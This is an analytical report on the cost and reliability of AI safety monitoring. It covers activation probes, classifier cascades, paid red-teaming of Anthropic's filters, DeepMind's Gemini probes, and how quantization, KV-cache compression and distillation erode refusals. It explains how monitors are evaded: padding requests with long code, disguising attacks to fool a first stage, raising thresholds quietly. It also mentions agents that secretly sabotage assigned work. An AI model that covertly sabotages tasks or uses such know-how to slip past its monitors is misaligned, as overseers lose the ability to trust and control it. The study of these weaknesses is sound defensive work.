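Probes do less well when they are the only monitor. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on an open model with 70 billion weights to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could do serious damage. The probes used about a millionth of the computation of the language-model monitors they were compared with. With thresholds set to raise a false alarm on 1% of ordinary conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the serious ones and the best language model caught 55%. Neither is good enough to be the sole basis for refusing users.

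More elaborate probes narrow the gap with separate monitoring models. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, tested probes that learn which tokens and layers to rely on. On a large collection of harmful and harmless prompts, their best probe scored 88.6 on a measure that combines missed attacks with false alarms, against 88.9 for a separate model with 7 billion weights. A probe that gave all tokens and layers a fixed role scored 82.8. The best probe has 35 million weights, 0.5% as many as the separate model, so a simpler probe would lose accuracy and save little computation.

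Developers may also want to detect harm that no user requested, such as an agent quietly spoiling its assigned work. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes for this kind of sabotage outperformed every text monitor that saw only the agent's actions, at a fraction of the cost. The paper judges frontier developers' monitoring inadequate in light of recent incidents and recommends probes to any developer held back by cost. It also reports that false alarms could be a problem in real use. These probes can't detect a model's honest mistakes, because they pick up only what the model itself represents as true, and the activations of a model that is honestly mistaken contain no sign of deception.

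### Cascades

A false alarm matters much less if its only consequence is a second check. In a cascade, a cheap detector scores every request and passes suspicious ones to an expensive detector, which makes the decision. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues write the average cost per request as

cost = c1 + f × c2

where c1 is the cost of the cheap check, c2 is the cost of the expensive one, and f is the escalation rate. They calculate f from harmless requests only, on the assumption that harmful ones are a negligible part of real traffic.

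Anthropic's first cascade is a good test of the formula. Its first-stage classifier cost about a third as much as the second stage and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage costs 1 unit per request, the cascade costs an average of 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433, less than half the cost of running the second stage on everything. The first stage accounts for 0.333 of the 0.433, or 77%, which agrees with the share that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues reported.

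Most of the remaining savings were in the first stage. Halving the escalation rate would have cut the average cost from 0.433 to 0.383, or 12%, while making the first stage almost free would have cut it by 77%. Anthropic made the first stage almost free by replacing its classifier with a linear probe, and the escalation rate also fell, to 5.5%. With these changes, the formula gives a cost of 0.055, about an eighth of the earlier figure, which is consistent with the eightfold reduction Anthropic reported.

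Some of the savings also came from ordinary engineering. The first cascade cost 5.4 times less than the single classifier it replaced, but an updated classifier and a more efficient pipeline would have cut the cost threefold without any cascade. A lab under pressure to save on monitoring could evidently do so without monitoring less closely.

Once the first stage is nearly free, the cost of monitoring depends on the escalation rate. If twice as many requests look suspicious, the cost doubles. Labs can't be sure of the rate in advance because it depends on traffic they haven't seen. In one experiment in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, a threshold chosen on 100 harmless examples to keep false alarms below 10% had a false-alarm rate of 18.7% on new examples.

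The first and second checks can use the same kind of model. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) describes a probe that starts with the usual weighted sum of activations, then adds terms for combinations of two activations, three activations and so on. It can stop as soon as the score is clearly high or clearly low. Developers can also fix the number of terms for all requests, which the researchers describe as a "safety dial" for getting stronger protection by using more computing. A lab could also use the dial to weaken protection when its chips are busy, without users noticing, but these probes use so little computing that it would gain almost nothing by doing so.

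### Four systems under attack

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues paid outsiders to attack four successive versions of Anthropic's filters. They began with separate classifiers for requests and answers. Attackers had found ways to disguise harmful material so that neither the request nor the answer looked suspicious by itself, so the researchers replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with the request. The change raised the cost by 50%. They then built the two cascades.

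A high-risk failure in the table is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The overhead column is scaled so that the first system equals 100.

| System | Guarded model | Relative overhead | High-risk failures | Attempts | Production refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
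| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The newest system is the cheapest and has the lowest failure rate, about 0.005 per thousand attempts against 0.019 for the first system. But that rate is based on one failure in 198,000 attempts, which is very little evidence. If the newest system failed as often as the first, we would expect 3.7 failures in that many attempts, and the chance of seeing one or none would be about 12%. The evidence that it improves on the cascade of two classifiers is even weaker, because at the cascade's failure rate that chance would be close to 50%.

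Pooling the results gives somewhat better evidence. The three systems that judge requests and answers together had 8 failures in 993,000 attempts, while the older design had 13 in 695,000. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large in favour of the newer systems would occur a little less than one time in 20, so reading both sides of the conversation probably helped. The data show that replacing the first classifier with a probe didn't make the system dramatically less safe, but they can't show that it made the system safer.

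Even these odds are calculated as if every attempt were an independent trial of the same difficulty, which wasn't the case. The classifiers guarded different models, although the researchers argue that this hardly matters because the classifier provides most of the protection. For the two cascades, they also replaced half the test questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave the attackers sample questions with the marking scheme. After considerable effort with automated tools, experts working outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two classifiers, meaning methods that worked across the whole set of questions. The five failures in the table don't include these jailbreaks, so the counts understate what a determined and well-equipped attacker could do.

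The table's overhead figures are relative, and multiplying them by the 23.7% from 2025 would mix systems that guarded different models. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* separately gives an absolute figure for the newest system, which would add roughly 1% to the computing cost if applied to the traffic of Claude Opus 4.0. That percentage is low partly because Opus is a large model. The system actually guarded Sonnet 4.5, which sold for a fifth of the price of Opus, so the overhead there would be nearer 5% if costs followed prices. That would reduce the example lab's margin by 1.75 points, compared with 8.3 for the older classifiers.

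Anthropic also announced an 87% fall in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, measured from the 2025 research version. Its later rebuild of the same design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, so refusals had largely stopped being a problem before Anthropic added the probe. The fall from that rebuild was about a third, and the newest system refuses slightly more than the two before it.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

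Google DeepMind's probes had a harder task in one respect, because they looked for requests for help with cyberattacks, which closely resemble questions from people defending their own systems and, to some extent, ordinary programming questions. Kramár and colleagues tested the probes on requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with language models instructed to act as monitors. A cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Since the probe costs almost nothing, the formula implies that Flash checked only about 2% of the requests.

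The error bars are wide. The score also counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because nearly all requests are innocent. That weighting is sensible for a company with many users, but it means a monitor can score better while missing more attacks. The separate error rates are more informative, and the table gives them for monitors used without a cascade.

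| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Newly disguised attacks missed | Long ordinary requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11.4% | 55.4% | 10.6% | 41.8% | 0.2% |
| Averaging probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
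| DeepMind's selected probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |

The long inputs in these tests ran to hundreds of thousands of tokens of program code, with a harmful request somewhere inside. A probe that averages over all tokens misses almost every such attack, because a few suspicious tokens hardly move the average. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, isn't much better. Using the highest score anywhere in the input catches these attacks, but a long input offers many chances for a stray high score. One such probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of long ordinary requests. The probe DeepMind selected averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

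The attention probe and the selected probe perform within two percentage points of each other on short attacks, but on long attacks the attention probe misses 88% and the selected probe misses 3%. A lab that tested only short prompts would have judged them about equal and could have deployed the attention probe, which anyone can evade by pasting in enough code. The problem isn't limited to probes, since Flash-Lite, the cheaper language model, has a milder form of the same weakness.

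Developers can also fix the weakness by training on long inputs. An attention probe trained that way missed only 1.3% of long attacks, but the training cost 22 times as much. A developer pays for training once, so the extra cost is modest for a large service.

Attackers who adapt to the defence remain a problem. When DeepMind had another Gemini model disguise each attack, the selected probe missed twice as many disguised attacks as Flash did. The probe missed fewer of the jailbreaks already in circulation than Flash. Kramár and colleagues concluded that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. DeepMind still used the findings to put probes into the production version of Gemini, where they can stop the less inventive attackers, who are the majority, at very low cost.

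### When cheaper monitoring protects less

A cascade can't stop an attack that its first stage lets through. If the first stage flags 95% of attacks and the second catches 98% of those, the system stops 93%. That rate applies to attackers who don't tailor their methods to the filter. An attacker who finds a disguise that reliably fools the first stage can avoid the second entirely. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues therefore warned that even a small loss of quality in the first stage could give attackers a significant advantage. They had not tested their own detectors against people trying to defeat them.

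Protecting against such disguises requires a higher escalation rate, which uses more computing. When the threshold is low, the first stage passes anything faintly suspicious to the expensive model, which then does more work. A lab can save computing immediately by raising the threshold, but attacks that used to score just above it then go unexamined, and the lab won't find out unless it tests for them. Raising the threshold is the easiest way to weaken a sound cascade, and it requires no change to either model.

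As a partial defence, Anthropic's newest system scores an escalated exchange by weighting the probe at 55% and the classifier at 45%, so a very high score from one can outweigh a slightly low score from the other. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that the probe and classifier tend to share fewer mistakes than two separate classifiers do. In their tests on stored attacks, combining the probe with the small classifier stopped more attacks than combining that classifier with a second one, which costs far more to run than the probe. The probe helps more because it uses information inside the main model that an outside classifier can't access.

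Extra computing doesn't guarantee better monitoring. OpenAI reported that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform its gpt-oss-safeguard models, which use more computing to reason through a written policy. The reasoning models are more flexible, because the company can change the policy without retraining them. OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and a lot of computing for its internal safety reasoner, then adjusts the policies as it learns how people use the product. A fall in safety computing after a launch could therefore reflect either better knowledge of the risk or just a wish to save computing, and an outsider who saw only the total couldn't tell which.

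In some cases OpenAI also lets the reasoner finish its check after the user has begun to receive the answer. This shortens the user's wait but doesn't change the computing cost. The protection is weaker against harm that a few seconds of text can cause, but it may be just as good against harm that requires a long series of exchanges, because the company can still step in.

The third premise holds only in some cases for monitors. *Constitutional Classifiers* showed, across five sizes, that shrinking a classifier lowers protection when its training and refusal rate stay the same. Letting a simple probe decide alone also lowers protection. Adding a probe in front of a strong classifier need not, if the lab keeps the threshold low and pays people to attack the new system rather than replaying attacks on the old one. The lab has to repeat that work for each new model, because a probe's weights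 fit only the activations of the model it was trained on.

Low-overhead monitoring has so far been shown only for a narrow task. Anthropic's 1% overhead covers protection against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which few customers ask about. Screening for cyberattacks is likely to require more computation, because many ordinary programming requests look similar to attacks and more of them would be escalated. A lab that ran ten separate systems, each with a 1% overhead, would be back at 10%. It could avoid much of that by letting several probes share one second-stage classifier, since the probes themselves require almost no computation.

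## What quantization and other compression do to refusals

A lab can make its answers cheaper by compressing the model, without changing its filters. It stands to save far more this way than by dropping a monitor that adds 1% to its computing, so a lab short of chips would have good reason to accept some loss of protection. In published tests, storing weights in 8 bits instead of 16 has rarely changed how often a model refuses harmful requests. At 4 bits, the results range from no change to the loss of most refusals, and they can differ between two compressed versions of one model that take up the same memory. However, nearly all the models tested were small, and a much larger one whose developer published the comparison hardly changed.

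### Fewer bits per weight

Developers usually store each weight of a finished model in 16 bits. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small number of permitted values. A common method takes a group of 64 neighbouring weights, finds the smallest and largest, and spaces the permitted values evenly between them.

Suppose the weights in a group run from −0.30 to 0.45. Four bits can represent 16 values, so the permitted values are 0.05 apart, and a weight of 0.12 becomes 0.10. Eight bits can represent 256 values, which are about 0.003 apart, and the same weight becomes 0.1206. The largest possible rounding error is 0.025 at 4 bits and about 0.0015 at 8 bits.

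The computer also has to store two numbers for each group to turn the codes back into weights. At 16 bits each, they add half a bit per weight, so a "4-bit" model takes 4.5 bits per weight, or 28% of its original memory. Large models often save a little less because developers leave the most sensitive parts in higher precision. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, describes one with 375 billion weights, which would take about 750 gigabytes at 16 bits. The developers' 8-bit version takes 391 gigabytes and their 4-bit version takes 230. The 4-bit version averaged 0.6 points lower than the 8-bit one on tests of ability.

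Smaller weights also make answers faster, because the chips have less to fetch from memory for each token. Epoch AI's calculation for Kimi K2.6 assumed 4-bit weights, which take 0.87 seconds to fetch over a 1,000-token answer. At 16 bits, fetching would take about 3.5 seconds. The real speedup is smaller because the chips do other work besides fetching. *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models* (Yang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that 4-bit weights let models with 8 and 32 billion weights produce tokens about 1.5 times as fast, which cuts the chip time per token by about a third.

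Engineers can also compress a model by pruning it, which means removing the weights that seem to matter least. Another option is to compress the key-value (KV) cache, the model's working memory, which holds the intermediate results for every token so far. The cache grows with the length of the text, and in a long agentic task it can take up more memory than the weights of a small model. Engineers can store it in fewer bits or discard the entries for tokens that seem unimportant.

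### Models that kept their quality and lost their refusals

People who compress a model normally check that it still works well. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined whether such a check also shows that the model still refuses harmful requests. The study covered 51 combinations of model and format, from six open models with up to about 7 billion weights. Six of the combinations were baselines for the other 45.

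In nine cases, answer quality stayed within 2 points of the baseline or improved, while refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. A developer who tested only quality would probably have approved all nine. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit methods that run sample text through the model and choose the rounding that best preserves its output.

| Format | Nominal bits | Compressed models tested | Kept quality but lost at least 10 points of refusals | Largest change in refusals according to a judge model, in points |
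|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 5 | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 2 | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 4 | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 4 | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

The formats whose names begin with Q belong to a family that people commonly use to run models on their own computers. In that family, refusals changed little until the weights were down to 3 bits. Q4_K_M changed refusals no more than the 5-bit format did, but AWQ and GPTQ, which use about as many bits as Q4_K_M, sometimes removed most of them. This may be because the sample text for AWQ and GPTQ contains few dangerous requests, so the methods do little to preserve how a model responds to them.

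The exact losses depend on the counting method. When a language model, the judge, labelled each reply as a refusal or not, the largest change in any 3-bit model was 8.2 points. A direct count of refusals gave 13.6 points for one 3-bit model, which is why it is among the nine cases. The largest AWQ and GPTQ losses exceed 50 points by either method. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 replies. Its labels matched the first judge's on 90% of them, and all nine cases stayed in the same category.

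The smallest Llama 3.2 model, with 1 billion weights, lost 62 points under AWQ and 68 under GPTQ. The 3-billion-weight version lost 23 and 21, and Mistral's 7-billion-weight model lost 16 and 12. Larger models may therefore lose less, though three models from two families are weak evidence of a trend.

Kadadekar also looked for a cheap way to detect lost refusals. The internal activity pattern that earlier research had linked to refusing stayed almost the same even where refusals had collapsed. The wording of refusals was a better sign, because models that had lost some tended to open the remaining ones in more varied ways. A score based on this change flagged all nine cases and a tenth, borderline one, while clearing 23 of the 45 compressed models. But the score was tuned on those same models, so a developer would have to recalibrate it before relying on it for others.

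### Replies that neither refuse nor help

A badly compressed model may produce nonsense, which an automatic test can count as compliance. In an extreme case reported by Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Google's Gemma-7B produced only irrelevant text after compression with SmoothQuant, an 8-bit method. Two safety tests still recorded a 100% success rate for harmful requests. The researchers excluded this model from their later analysis, but a less complete breakdown is easier to miss.

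Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, compared two sizes of the open model Qwen3. When they compressed the version with 1.7 billion weights to 4 bits, the share of harmful requests it appeared to fulfil rose from 57% to 78%, but the share of replies that were largely repetition also rose, from 3% to 42%. Of the compressed model's 450 replies, 349 counted as fulfilling the request and only 261 were coherent, so at least 88 repetitive replies must have counted as compliance. Compression increased the number of replies counted as compliance by 94, so most of the apparent loss of safety could be a loss of coherence, although a reply can include something harmful before it starts to repeat itself.

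The version with 4 billion weights stayed coherent at 4 bits and followed ordinary instructions about as well as before. It fulfilled 19.0% of harmful requests, up from 14.7%, but that is 13 more replies out of 300 and could easily be chance. It also complied with 53.7% of requests to deceive, up from 42.7%. Taken alone, that increase is harder to attribute to chance, and a general breakdown can't explain it. But Agnihotri and colleagues didn't calculate confidence intervals, and with so many comparisons, one or two large differences may appear by chance. Under AWQ, the same model fulfilled fewer harmful requests than the original.

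Tests that search for stock phrases such as "I cannot" can also miss refusals. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, examined a typical phrase detector on eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights and found that it missed refusals written with a curly apostrophe and refusals that came after a long preamble. After they corrected the detector, 4-bit compression appeared to reduce refusals by 4.7 points on average. When they calibrated the results against labels from two people, they estimated that harmful compliance had risen by only 2.6 points. The two people often disagreed, so even this figure is rough.

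The results varied widely around the average. Four of the eight models refused significantly less often at 4 bits. One of them, SmolLM2-1.7B, refused 18.5 points less often at 4 bits but 10 points more often at 8 bits.

Yang and colleagues separated refusals from failed attempts to comply in reasoning models. They sent two sets of 50 jailbreaks to three open reasoning models and had GPT-4o rate how harmful each answer was on a six-point scale. Compression often lowered the rating, usually because the model tried to comply but reasoned poorly, and seldom because it refused more. The results for 4-bit weights were mixed. Under GPTQ, the 8-billion-parameter model's average rating rose from 2.92 to 3.54 on the first set of jailbreaks and fell from 0.70 to 0.10 on the second. Its accuracy on a mathematics competition also fell, from 47% to 27%. Pruning a quarter of the weights barely changed any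 model's ratings on the first set, but saved only 10 to 20% of the memory.

The lower ratings have some meaning, since a model that fails at a harmful task does less damage than one that succeeds. But they are a poor basis for a safety margin, because the protection comes from the model's incompetence, which the lab will try to fix in its next version.

### Testing a compressed model against its original

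The most careful of these experiments is Kaya's (2026) *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, which tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights. Kaya registered the main tests in advance, in dated entries in a private repository, and compared each compressed model with its original on the same prompts.

Such a comparison needs a control, because replies change for trivial reasons. At 8 bits, rounding barely affects the probabilities a model assigns to ordinary text. Yet only 7 to 35% of the 8-bit replies matched the original model's word for word, and the judge model changed its verdict on 3 to 10% of prompts. The changes in verdict went in both directions and left the overall rate of harmful replies about the same. Kaya attributed them to replies close to the border between complying and refusing, where a different early word can lead to either.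 Abbas and colleagues found that with one common 8-bit method, a model's answer could even depend on which other requests were in the same batch. A single newly answered request is therefore no evidence that compression weakened a model, and researchers need to check whether more prompts change in one direction than in the other.

Llama-3.2-3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts after 4-bit quantization. Kaya sent the same 400 prompts to both versions. The original complied with 180 and the 4-bit version with 139, a fall of 10.3 percentage points. The original alone complied with 54 prompts, and the 4-bit version alone with 13. If compression had made no difference, those 67 prompts would have split about evenly, and the chance of a split this lopsided would be less than one in a million.

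The 4-bit Llama also refused harmless requests worded like jailbreaks more often than before quantization, so it had not become better at recognising harm. In Kaya's exploratory comparison, which took these requests from an existing test set, the refusal rate rose by 5.7 percentage points. The model refused plainly worded harmless requests about as often as before.

Qwen2.5-3B moved the other way in a test that started each reply with the first eight tokens of a compliant answer. According to the judge model, the original gave harmful content in 18.0% of cases and the 4-bit version in 24.2%. By Kaya's own labels, made without knowing which version had written each reply, the increase was 19.4 points, with a confidence interval from 6 to 33. Harmful content clearly increased, but the size of the increase is uncertain, mainly because most replies were cut off before it was obvious whether they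 would turn harmful. The third model, Qwen3-4B, did not change significantly in either test.

### Why the particular rounding error matters

Any change to the weights as large as 4-bit rounding might have caused both shifts. To test this, Kaya built models with artificial errors of the same size. The "mirror" model reversed the sign of each rounding error, so a weight of 0.12 that rounding had turned into 0.10 became 0.14 instead. Three other models kept the real errors but shuffled them among the weights in each group, and three had random noise of matching size.

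The table shows the change in harmful or compliant replies relative to the original, in percentage points. A positive number means less protection.

| Version | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, compliant start | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 8.5 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Standard 4-bit | 4.5 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.5 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.5 | conversion failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4, another 4-bit format | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
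| Q4_K_M | 5.0 | −1.2 | +2.5 |
| Mirrored error | – | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Average of six shuffled or random errors | – | +0.4 | −1.1 |

On average, the shuffled and random errors didn't shift either model much, although they changed the weights as much as the real errors did. Reversing the real errors reversed the estimated shift, though neither reversed result was statistically clear on its own. The shift grew when Kaya doubled the real errors and shrank when Kaya halved them. Plausibly, each rounding error pushes the model slightly towards refusing or complying. Random errors mostly cancel out, but those from a particular method on a particular model may happen to add up.

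The size of the errors may still account for part of the effect. The three Llama models with shuffled errors showed an average fall of 4.8 points, nearly half the real shift, and six artificial models per case give only a rough estimate of a typical disturbance's effect. We also don't know what the real errors change inside the model. They moved its internal state along the direction linked to refusal, as expected, but the state also moved along that direction in versions whose behaviour stayed the same.

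These results help explain why earlier studies disagreed about 4-bit models. Kadadekar found that AWQ lowered Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate by 23 percentage points, whereas Kaya's AWQ version of that model showed no significant change. The two studies used different prompts, and probably different conversions with different rounding errors, so both results may be right.

The usual checks wouldn't reveal the problem either. With half the real quantization error, Llama predicted ordinary text almost as well as the original model, but its rate of complying with jailbreaks had already fallen by 5.8 percentage points. MXFP4 harmed text prediction more than any other format but didn't change Qwen2.5-3B's refusals.

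The third premise, that cheaper substitutes protect less, is therefore true of some 4-bit models and false of others. If a lab tests each version and finds a loss of protection, it can try another rounding method at about the same cost. In Kaya's jailbreak test, about 17% of verdicts changed. At that rate, 400 prompts give a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Narrowing it to 1 point would take about 6,400 prompts, which is very little computing for a company that answers millions of requests a day.

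The lab would have to repeat the test for different kinds of harm and in different languages. Al Hakim and colleagues sent harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B in English and Arabic. After GPTQ compression, the share of safe replies fell from 83% to 79% in English and from 32% to 15% in Arabic. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share hardly changed in English but fell by 9 percentage points in Arabic.

### Compressing the working memory

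Compressing the KV cache changes what the model retains of the conversation but doesn't change its weights. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) reports how many of 320 harmful requests several open models refused as the cache was rounded to fewer bits.

| Model | Uncompressed cache | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 72.8% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 71.6% | 13.4% |
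| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 76.6% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 51.9% | 50.6% | 49.7% | 32.8% | 16.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 37.5% | 36.2% | 38.4% | 35.9% | 6.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.6% | 33.8% | 33.4% | 32.2% | 18.4% |

Refusals barely changed at 8 and 4 bits but collapsed at 2. The paper gives more weight to individual reversals, which are common even where the totals hold steady. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B complied with 20% of the requests it had previously refused, or about 23 of 114. It must also have started refusing about 16 requests it used to answer, since total refusals fell by only 7. Kaya's 8-bit control suggests that many of these reversals reflect the ordinary instability of borderline replies, so the totals are a better measure of whether protection fell.

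Discarding parts of the cache seems riskier, although two studies appear to disagree. *AnchorKV* (Ni and Lao, 2026) reports that one kind of automated jailbreak succeeded 63% of the time, up from 30%, when Llama-3.1-8B's cache kept a quarter of its tokens. Yang and colleagues cut the cache more severely and saw harmfulness ratings fall, in one case from 2.92 to 0.78. The results probably differ because Ni and Lao counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, while Yang and colleagues rated the content. The models refused less in both studies, but in the second they had also lost so much of the context that their answers were often useless.

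A provider is unlikely to sell a model in that state. One of Yang's 32-billion-parameter models fell from solving 67% of competition problems to 37%, which customers would notice. The risk is greater with milder compression that leaves ordinary answers intact, as in Ni and Lao's experiment, where the average score on long documents fell by only 1.6 points.

### Repairs and what they cost

Ni and Lao's repair changes which tokens the model discards. They started with a compressor that scores each token by how much attention it receives and keeps the highest scorers. They compared the cache entries for harmful and harmless prompts to find the direction that separates them, then subtracted a penalty from the score of each token whose entry pointed towards harm. At the best setting, the jailbreak's success rate fell from 68% to 13%, and the model lost another point on long documents. When they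 set the penalty 30 times higher, the success rate rose to 78%, higher than with no repair.

Ni and Lao's repair is better supported than their explanation for it. They suggest that compression weakens refusals by discarding the harmful words that would have prompted a refusal. But the penalty they use as the repair makes the compressor discard such words more readily, which seems to conflict with that explanation. They also ran the repair with only one random seed and counted refusals by looking for set phrases, so the repair still needs a test that looks at the content of the replies.

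To protect refusals during compression, Al Hakim and colleagues estimated how much changing each weight would affect the model's responses to harmful prompts, and subtracted how much it would affect the model's general ability. They added a similar score for social bias, kept the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 4 bits. With this method, Llama-3.1-8B replied safely to 66% of harmful requests in Korean, compared with 10% under ordinary AWQ and 15% before compression.

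A repair like this should at best restore the original's behaviour, so an improvement of 51 points over the original suggests that the remaining rounding errors were pushing the model towards refusal, much as they did in Kaya's Llama. If so, the model might also refuse harmless requests more often.

Memory use is a bigger objection. The main experiment kept 60% of the weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4, for an average of 11.2 bits per weight. That is more than an ordinary 8-bit model needs, and in the same study two 8-bit methods stayed within 4 points of the original on every safety test. Keeping only 20% of the weights at 16 bits lowers the average to 6.4 bits, which is less than an 8-bit model needs. The model then still resisted harmful requests better than the original, but its score on a multiple-choice safety test fell by nearly 3 points.

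A developer can also prepare the model before compressing it. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a short extra stage after safety training, meant to keep the model refusing when its weights change slightly. The stage repeatedly shifts the weights a little in a random direction and then equally far in the opposite direction, measures how well the model meets its safety objective after each shift, and adjusts the weights towards the better result. The developer pays for this stage once, and it adds nothing to the cost of each answer. Kaya's experiments give some reason to doubt that it is enough, because a model that withstands random errors may still be vulnerable to a particular rounding error. Liu and colleagues partly allow for this by concentrating on layers where either random noise or actual quantization does the most damage.

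### Large models and labs' own compression

Most of these experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion weights, and the researchers usually compressed them with public tools, as a hobbyist or small company would. The largest models in Yang's study had 32 billion weights. Flagship commercial models are much larger, and the labs that serve them have their own compression methods and can repeat the safety training if a test goes badly.

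The most relevant published comparison is for an open model with 501 billion weights, which the AI company Reflection released in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that the model refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests at 16 bits, 89.7% at 8 bits and 88.5% at 4 bits. These differences are much smaller than the losses in the worst small models. The rates are averages over many kinds of harm, so a gain in one category could offset a loss in another, but they show that a developer can compress a very large model to 4 bits with little change in its overall refusal rate.

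Model size may be part of the reason. Al Hakim and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger models behaved more consistently across quantization methods. Training a model for low precision may not avoid the problem. In some studies it weakened refusals more than rounding a finished model did, perhaps because any further training can erode them.

Even a small drop in refusals can matter when other safeguards depend on the model to refuse most harmful requests. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and a separate filter stops 95% of the answers it gives to the rest. On average, 0.5 answers per 100 requests get through. If compression cuts refusals to 80, the average rises to 1, which doubles the user's chance of success even though the filter works as well as before. For harms that no filter covers, the number rises from 10 to 20.

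Compression might also affect activation probes, because rounding slightly changes the activations they read. These experiments didn't test probes as filters, so a lab that relies on probes would need to retest them on the compressed model.

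## Smaller and distilled models

A lab can cut its costs far more by serving a smaller model than by compressing a large one. Anthropic charges a fortieth as much per token for Haiku 5.5 as for Opus 5.5. In published experiments, small open models often refused less after researchers trained them on a stronger model's answers, and some refused less even when most of those answers were refusals. Anthropic's small model, however, refuses harmful requests about as often as the company's larger models. It is more vulnerable to instructions that attackers hide in the material it reads, which matters most when it works as an agent with access to private data.

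### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains a model that is cheap to run, the student, to imitate a stronger one, the teacher. The developer collects thousands of prompts, has the teacher answer them, and adjusts the student's weights to make similar answers more likely.

A student can learn more if the developer also has the teacher's probabilities for each token. Suppose the teacher gives "large" a 60% chance of being the next word, "big" 30% and everything else 10%. The written answer shows only that the teacher chose "large", while the probabilities show that "big" would also have been reasonable. Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, combined both signals in one formula:

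loss = (1 − α) × L1 + α × L2

L1 is large when the student gives a low probability to the reference answer, and L2 is large when its probabilities differ from the teacher's. α is set to 0.5, which weights the two equally. If the student gave the three options 40%, 40% and 20%, L2 would be 0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.09. L2 is zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Companies don't always reveal these probabilities, so outsiders who distil a commercial model often have only its written answers.

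Quantization keeps the same model and rounds its weights. A developer can also train a small model from scratch on ordinary text and then give it safety training of its own, so its refusals don't depend on a teacher model. With routing, software estimates how hard each request is and sends the easy ones to a cheaper model, without changing any weights.

Commercial small models may combine several of these methods. According to Anthropic (2026), Haiku 5.5 had its own pretraining, then substantial further training, and its training data included text generated by other models. Training on such text can amount to distillation, but Anthropic describes Opus 5.5 in similar terms, so outsiders can't tell how much of Haiku's behaviour comes from a teacher model.

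### Why refusals can fail to transfer

Developers usually distil a model to make it better at ordinary work, so they use ordinary prompts, which a well-trained teacher almost never refuses. If one answer in 1,000 were a refusal, a set of 15,000 examples would contain only 15. The teacher might refuse every request for a nerve agent, but those refusals would not appear in the student's training data.

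A student that has already had safety training can also stop refusing harmful requests. Each harmless example trains it to start answering straight away, and after thousands of them it may do the same with harmful requests. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when new training erases earlier behaviour in this way. If all the examples are harmless, neither part of the loss formula guards against this, because neither measures how the student responds to a harmful request.

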